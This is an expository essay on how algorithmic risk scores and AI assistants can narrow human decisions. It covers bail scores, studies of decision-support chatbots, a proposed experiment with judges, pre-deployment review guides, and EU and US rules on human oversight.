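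In an earlier trial, where a similar aid appeared at every other message, some students found the extra steps annoying. Jin and colleagues therefore made HelpCoach appear only when a question was too vague.

HelpCoach would not have helped Maya. The prompt "Give me step-by-step instructions for applying stain-blocking primer to plaster" specifies a topic and a kind of help, so it would presumably earn all three stars. A specific question can still be the wrong one, and the effort of refining it might even have made Maya more committed to painting.

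The researchers also adjusted their chatbot to give students only the help they had requested. The share of its replies to specific questions that kept to the requested kind of help rose from 31 to 61 per cent. This is sensible for students, because unrequested answers can let them skip work they need to do to learn. But Maya needed a warning about damp that she had not requested, and a chatbot that kept strictly to her request would leave it out.

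There is less evidence that questions change how people think once the system is gone. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed people who discussed fake news with an AI over four weeks, and found that the conversations built no lasting skill at spotting it. People whose conversations included more guided questions were better at spotting fake news before the AI helped them, with a correlation of 0.46, but this may be only because the AI asked more questions of people who were already good at the task.

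### An assistant that follows a decision framework

The most elaborate of these designs takes the user through the stages of a decision. *Beyond Black Boxes* describes Aristotle, a system of ten AI assistants for managers working on strategy. One assistant checks whether the manager has described a suitable problem, and another helps refine the description. Four more help the manager build a theory of how a plan would create value, and the last four help test and compare such theories.

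If a restaurant owner said she needed to advertise more, the first two assistants might help her see that her real problem was customers who came once and never returned. This part of Aristotle bears most directly on question substitution, but the researchers left it out of their experiment because they wanted to test a simple version first. They kept only one assistant that proposed theories, another that explained them, and a third that passed each message to one of the two.

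The 976 managers who took part online in December 2024 watched a three-minute video about the method and then wrote at least 250 words on how to build a profitable technology company that would halve restaurants' food waste within five years. They estimated their chance of success and revised their plans, either alone, with ordinary GPT-4o, or with the reduced Aristotle, which ran on the same model.

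Two experts rated the managers' plans from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool, if any, each manager had used. Ordinary chat improved the plans by 0.26 points compared with revising alone. Aristotle, the structured assistant, made no significant difference to their quality, but managers who used it raised their estimates of success by an average of 3.3 percentage points more than those who revised alone.

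Some managers may have benefited more than the average suggests. Among the 184 with at least ten years' experience, Aristotle improved the plans by 0.42 points, while chat had no significant effect. The paper's summary says this happened "without confidence inflation", but these managers' confidence rose by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. That could be reasonable, since their plans had improved. Among the 113 managers with doctorates, Aristotle raised expectations of success by 8.4 percentage points with no significant gain in plan quality. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the study compared several groups on many measures.

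Part of the explanation may be that people hardly used the system. Participants who sent messages sent an average of 2.1, and 39 per cent asked only one question. A framework with many steps can't do much for someone who leaves after the first. All the managers also worked on the food waste problem as the researchers had stated it, so the experiment could not show whether a framework helps people find a better problem.

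### An experiment with bail judges

To test whether a design keeps the decision question in view, researchers could give judges facts that matter to the decision but not to the score. Two files might describe the same man with the same 20 per cent risk of missing court. In one, his two children have nobody else to look after them, and in the other he has no children. Each judge would see only one of the two. Let

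*S* = P(release | children) − P(release | no children).

If judges who see a bare score release 55 per cent of the men with children and 50 per cent of those without, *S* is 5 percentage points. If judges using another design release 65 and 45 per cent, *S* is 20 points. Both groups of judges release about half the men overall, so comparing only the overall release rates would miss the difference.

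Researchers could compare five designs:

- a file without a score
- a file with the score shown at once
- a file in which the judge enters a provisional order and a reason before seeing the score
- a score with arguments for and against release
- a score with the question "What else would this order change?"

A design that included the question "Does he have children?" would raise *S* simply by directing judges to the answer. Some files should therefore contain relevant facts that no prompt or argument mentions, such as a hospital operation due next week. Some facts should count against release, such as a threat to the colleague who reported the theft, because otherwise a design that merely made judges lenient might appear to work. Other files should mention something irrelevant, such as the football team the man supports. If a design makes judges respond as strongly to his football team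 as to his having children, it has only given them more room for favouritism.

Judges might also release fathers because they think fathers are more likely to return to court. A separate group would estimate the risk in each file to check for this, as in Green and Chen's experiment. A few files would contain an obvious error in the score, to measure overreliance on its own.

Richardson and colleagues propose auditing how people and machines solve problems, as well as the results. In this experiment, the computer could record which pages each judge opened and for how long. The order form should also leave space for conditions, so that a judge who realises the man only needs a lift to court can say so. Raters could then grade the judges' reasons on a scale like the one Maier and colleagues used, from reasons that repeat the score to reasons that change what the court is trying to achieve.

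The experiment would need many judges. If each judge gets one design, about half of the defendants go home, and each version of a file receives *n* decisions under each design, then the difference in *S* between two designs has a standard error of about 1/√*n*. A four-in-five chance of detecting a 10-point difference requires a standard error of about 3.6 points, so *n* is roughly 780. Five designs with two versions of the file would need about 7,800 decisions, or some 325 judges with 24 test files each. This treats a judge's decisions as independent, which they would not quite be, so the true number could be different. The study would be large but possible, since the experiment on poor and affluent defendants recruited 340 judges.

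Each file should have a time limit of about four minutes, because a design that works only when judges have half an hour would be of little use in a busy court. If one of the designs did well, a trial with real defendants should assign it to whole courtrooms rather than to alternate cases, to avoid the carry-over between cases that Raji and Liu described.

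## Procedures and legal rules that restore the question

County officials and legislators, not judges or the people who design the screen, choose whether a court buys a risk score. They can also decide what a judge must consider besides the score.

### Reviewing a proposal before anyone builds it

Michigan's unemployment agency used fraud-detection software called MiDAS for more than two years before realising that the software had falsely flagged over 90 per cent of its cases. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) cite this failure in *The Situate AI Guidebook* to argue that agencies should question a project early, because a team that has invested in an idea may be reluctant to consider others. Most toolkits for responsible AI come too late for this because they assume someone has already decided to build the system.

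Their own guide lists 132 questions for a public agency to discuss when someone proposes an AI tool. Of these, 52 are about goals and intended use, and only 18 are about data and modelling. They wrote the guide over eight months with 32 people, including managers, developers and frontline workers from four American agencies and advocates from three community groups. A facilitator invites staff to a workshop, notes where they disagree, and writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it and the main arguments against it. The agency then publishes the report and asks for comments.

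A workshop can end with a recommendation to drop the project. One developer told the researchers that managers had asked for a model to find fraud where nobody yet suspected any. The developer struggled to learn what problem the model was supposed to solve, and saw that the model would refer more cases than the agency could investigate. A workshop might have revealed this in an afternoon, because participants have to give evidence that the problem exists and that technology could help.

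Another question in the guide resembles the perfect-score test for question substitution. Participants imagine that the tool perfectly improves its target outcome, then consider what problems this might create elsewhere.

Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, sketch a review focused on whether a system predicts what its designers think it predicts. Reviewers first describe the decision and say what they would ask an oracle that could answer any question about the future. They then list the outcomes in the agency's records and explain how each differs from the oracle's answer, and for whom it differs most.

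In child welfare, the underlying question might be whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The records may show only whether someone phoned the hotline about the child again, or whether the county removed the child from home. People sometimes phone about children who are safe, and they phone more often about poor families regardless of the true risk. A child may also be in danger without anyone phoning.

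This exercise exposes bad proxies well, but it can leave the decision question too narrow. In Coston and colleagues' sample answers, a decision not to investigate a family counts as successful if the child is not at risk. They note that an investigation may help a family by bringing it public services, but not that it may also do harm. They also describe bail as a decision based on the likelihood of a missed court date or a new arrest, without mentioning liberty. These are only illustrations, but they suggest that a careful reviewer could find a valid target for one part of a decision and treat it as valid for the whole decision. Reviewers should therefore list every consideration before they turn to the oracle.

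Wang and colleagues argue that developers should have to justify a system before it is used, rather than critics having to prove afterwards that it does harm. They provide 27 questions, between two and five for each of their seven objections, and would bar developers who cannot answer them satisfactorily from deploying the system. They expect a stronger justification when mistakes are serious, when the system imposes a burden rather than offering an opportunity, and when people cannot go elsewhere. Bail decisions meet all three conditions, while choosing who receives holiday adverts meets none.

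### A bail score under review

Suppose the warehouse worker's county is considering buying COMPAS. The first and last rows of this table come from Wang and colleagues, who list what COMPAS predicts and the decisions it informs. The other rows are what reviewers might write.

| Step in the review | Answer for bail |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to release a defendant before trial, or what bail to set |
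| Considerations | Attendance, public safety, the defendant's liberty, harm to his family |
| Questions for an oracle | Will he come to court if released? Would a reminder or a lift help? Will he hurt anyone? What would jail do to his job and children? |
| Outcomes in the records | Missed dates and new arrests, but only for people who were released |
| Target variable | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear |

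The target in the table covers a longer period than a bail order does. If the worker's trial is six weeks away, an arrest twenty months from now would still count towards the target, although no bail order could prevent it. The target also covers only the first and third questions for the oracle, and those imperfectly. Even complete answers to all the questions would not settle how much weight the county should give to a man's liberty.

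Next, the reviewers imagine that the tool is perfect. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 defendants would miss court, and that the tool identifies exactly those 200. The court jails each of them for six weeks, so nobody misses a hearing, but together they spend 1,200 weeks in jail. If a reminder or a lift would have brought 120 of them to court, 720 of those weeks were unnecessary. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers design many automated systems to solve prediction problems. Reviewers therefore have to raise the choice of intervention themselves.

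They should also check whether the tool suits their county. Wang and colleagues report that in some places using the Public Safety Assessment, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in the data used to build the tool. Thresholds based on those data led courts there to detain too many people. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that higher bail can itself make reoffending more likely. If so, a court that raises bail because of a high score would help bring about the reoffending that the score predicted.

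The reviewers could reject the score and spend the money on reminders and transport. Or they could keep the prediction but change the decision it informs, so that court staff call defendants with high scores. The score would still not identify the people a call would help most, but a mistake would waste a few minutes instead of keeping someone in jail for six weeks.

If a court rejects the score, its judges rely on their own predictions, which are often worse. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harms. A fair review would therefore apply the same questions to the court's existing practice.

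None of this work shows that such reviews lead to better choices. The agencies that helped with the guidebook planned to pilot it, Coston and colleagues describe their protocol as a skeleton, and Wang and colleagues drew their questions from past failures. The guidebook also lets an agency select which questions to discuss, so managers who have already made up their minds could leave out the awkward ones.

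### Reasons, goals and audits

If the county buys the score, it could require judges to give written reasons that address every consideration the law recognises. The order form might have separate lines for attendance, safety, liberty, family and conditions short of jail. Judges would fill in every line, even when they follow the software. Kentucky's judges and Poland's counsellors had to explain their decisions only when they departed from the software's output, which made it easier to agree.

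The county could also ask the judge to record the goal before the score appears. For the warehouse worker, the goal might be that he attends his trial and keeps his job. The judge can then compare the 20 per cent score with that goal, and six weeks in jail plainly fails the second half of it. An organisation can also record its goal before it starts a project. If CarCorp had kept its first definition of a good lead in view, somebody might have asked what a credit score of 500 had to do with it.

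In experiments on a similar procedure, people gave a provisional answer before they saw the system's, and this reduced overreliance. But they were answering the system's question rather than recording their own goal, so the idea that recording a goal protects the wider question is still only a proposal.

Audits usually compare predictions with outcomes, for example by checking whether about 20 per cent of defendants given a 20 per cent risk of missing court did miss it. A court can pass that audit even if its judges read only the score. In an audit of decisions, a second judge would read a sample of complete files, without knowing what the defendants did later, and note any important consideration that the first judge's order did not address.

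The sample should include orders that followed the software. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 orders followed it and 100 did not, and that the auditor reads 50 of each. If 20 of the first 50 and 5 of the second ignored something important, the estimate for all 1,000 orders is

900 × 20/50 + 100 × 5/50 = 370.

An auditor who read only the overrides would have found the problem in about 10 orders and missed it in the other 360. Researchers have examined past decisions in a similar way, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with hospital enrolments, but the studies of courts and agencies described so far did not test whether regular audits improve later decisions.

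### What the laws require of a decision

European data protection law gives people a right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. An organisation might avoid this rule by having an employee sign whatever the computer produces. The main ruling on this problem is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, from the Court of Justice of the European Union. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay, and a lender had refused a consumer a loan because of its score.

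The court had to decide whether SCHUFA was making a decision when it produced a credit score, since the bank was the one that refused the loan. Nobody disputed that refusing credit was the kind of decision the law covers, or that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The court held that producing a score counts as a decision when the bank "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and that treating the scoring as mere preparation would have left a gap in people's protection (Law360, *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*).

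The ruling turns on the effect of the score rather than on who signed the decision, so it comes close to recognising question substitution in law. Polish counsellors changed the profiles in 0.58 per cent of cases, so by the same reasoning the profiles look very much like decisions. However, the court was considering a score that one company supplied to another.

But a bank's refusal rate, like a judge's override rate, does not show how people reached their decisions. A bank could stop refusing "almost all" low-scoring applicants by approving ten of every 100 at random, without considering anyone's circumstances. The ruling also does not ban credit scores. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden so that it could decide whether a German exemption allows this kind of scoring.

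Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it.

These are mainly protections against overreliance. A judge who understood what "20 per cent" meant, and knew how to override it, would have everything on that list and could still jail the warehouse worker without considering his children. There is also no evidence yet of how Article 14 works in practice, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

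American health insurance rules go further by specifying what a decision must be based on. Under a Medicare rule that took effect in January 2024, private plans must base decisions about whether care is necessary on the individual patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. In guidance the following month, the agency that runs Medicare said that a plan may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care, but must reassess the patient before ending care and may not rely on the prediction alone. In April 2025 the agency left a further proposal on AI out of its final rules, which did not affect the 2024 requirements.

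California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies a similar principle to state-regulated health plans. Software must take into account the patient's own history and circumstances rather than rely solely on data about a group. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary.

Under these rules, the insurer of the elderly patient with a 20-day forecast has to find out whether she can manage at home, rather than how long similar patients stayed. But a regulator would find it hard to enforce a requirement about what a doctor considers, because, as the reports about Cigna suggest, the signature on a denial looks the same whether the doctor spent one second or ten minutes on the case. The regulator would need records of which files the doctor opened and for how long, as well as the denial itself.

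### Whether people can do what the rules expect

Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiment with Chen, argues that much of this regulation rests on a false assumption, because people cannot reliably provide any of the protection it promises. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement.

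His evidence is that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London, for instance, believed three times as many facial recognition matches as were correct. Training reduces the problem but does not remove it, and explanations can make people trust wrong answers more. The task is also inherently awkward, because an agency adopts an algorithm that predicts better than its staff and then asks the same staff to spot its bad predictions.

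Green adds that such policies do harm by making flawed systems seem safe and shifting blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Green's best example of confused reasoning is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS at sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that can't change any is useless. His argument is slightly too strong, since a score could properly change the judge's estimate of risk while leaving the judge to decide how much risk should count.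 But the court gave judges no way to separate those two judgments, and Green and Chen's experiment suggests that people do not separate them unaided.

Defenders of human oversight can answer that most of Green's evidence concerns people's ability to catch wrong predictions. A judge may be bad at this and still be the only person in the process who can learn that the warehouse worker has two children. Green anticipates this objection and agrees that some decisions need human judgement. But he points out that people give more weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises, so having a person present does not guarantee that the children will affect the decision.

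The field evidence is also more mixed than his argument suggests. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County overrode many faulty scores, and the Dane County judge's decisions did better than the tool's recommendations. But in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, most judges did worse than the software. These results suggest that oversight works in some places but that a law can't assume it will.

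That supports Green's alternative, which he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show in writing that it suits the decision and that people can use it as intended. The more discretion a decision needs and the less trustworthy the algorithm, the smaller the algorithm's role should be. Bail needs a lot of discretion, so judges would decide it without a score by default, unless experiments showed that a score improved decisions. Researchers would test how well people decide with the software, first with laypeople and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's case. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has required something similar for surveillance technology since 2018, including a public discussion before the city council votes.

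Institutional oversight also depends on people, and an accuracy figure may impress a council as much as a score impresses a judge. But councillors consider the matter once, with time to prepare and opponents present, while the judge has forty cases to hear that day.

### Reasons or standard text

A duty to give reasons could also become a formality. Most hearings that Esthappan observed already opened with a stock statement about the risk score, and Kentucky's judges could depart from the state's advice with the words "flight risk". A judge who must fill in five lines for each of forty defendants will soon settle on a standard phrase for each line, such as "I have considered the defendant's family circumstances", which can be true even if the judge gave them almost no thought.

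Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability in 1999 and concluded that having to justify a decision makes people think more carefully under particular conditions. They must learn that they will have to explain themselves before they decide, without knowing what their audience wants to hear. The audience should be well informed and interested in how they reached the decision. Otherwise, people tend to defend what they have already decided or say what they expect will please the audience. In a later experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people who expected to account for their accuracy or overall performance on a simulated flight task were less likely to make errors by following an automated aid.

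The experiment measured overreliance, so it is only indirect evidence about question substitution. Still, the research suggests that a court should tell judges, before they open the file, that they will have to give reasons, and that another judge with no stake in whether the order matched the score should read those reasons. A form that the judge fills in after signing the order, and that a clerk merely files, has neither advantage.

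The obvious objection to requiring reasons is that they take time. At two minutes for each defendant, they would add 80 minutes to a day with forty cases. The court could instead require them in a random tenth of cases, which would take about eight minutes, and tell the judge which ones only after the judge has read all the files. The judge would then have to read every file closely enough to give reasons, though some judges might take the risk of not doing so. Nobody seems to have tried this with risk scores.

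A court could easily check whether its reasons have become standard text by removing the names from ten orders, shuffling the reasons, and asking a reader to match them to the ten files. If the reader does no better than random guessing, which gets one right on average, the reasons don't distinguish one defendant from another.

Language models make this check less useful, because a judge can now have a model read the file and draft a paragraph about the worker's job, his children and the six weeks in jail. The reader would immediately match that paragraph to the right file, even if the judge had looked only at the score. The court would then have to check the orders themselves, to see whether judges release defendants more often when their children have nobody else to look after them.
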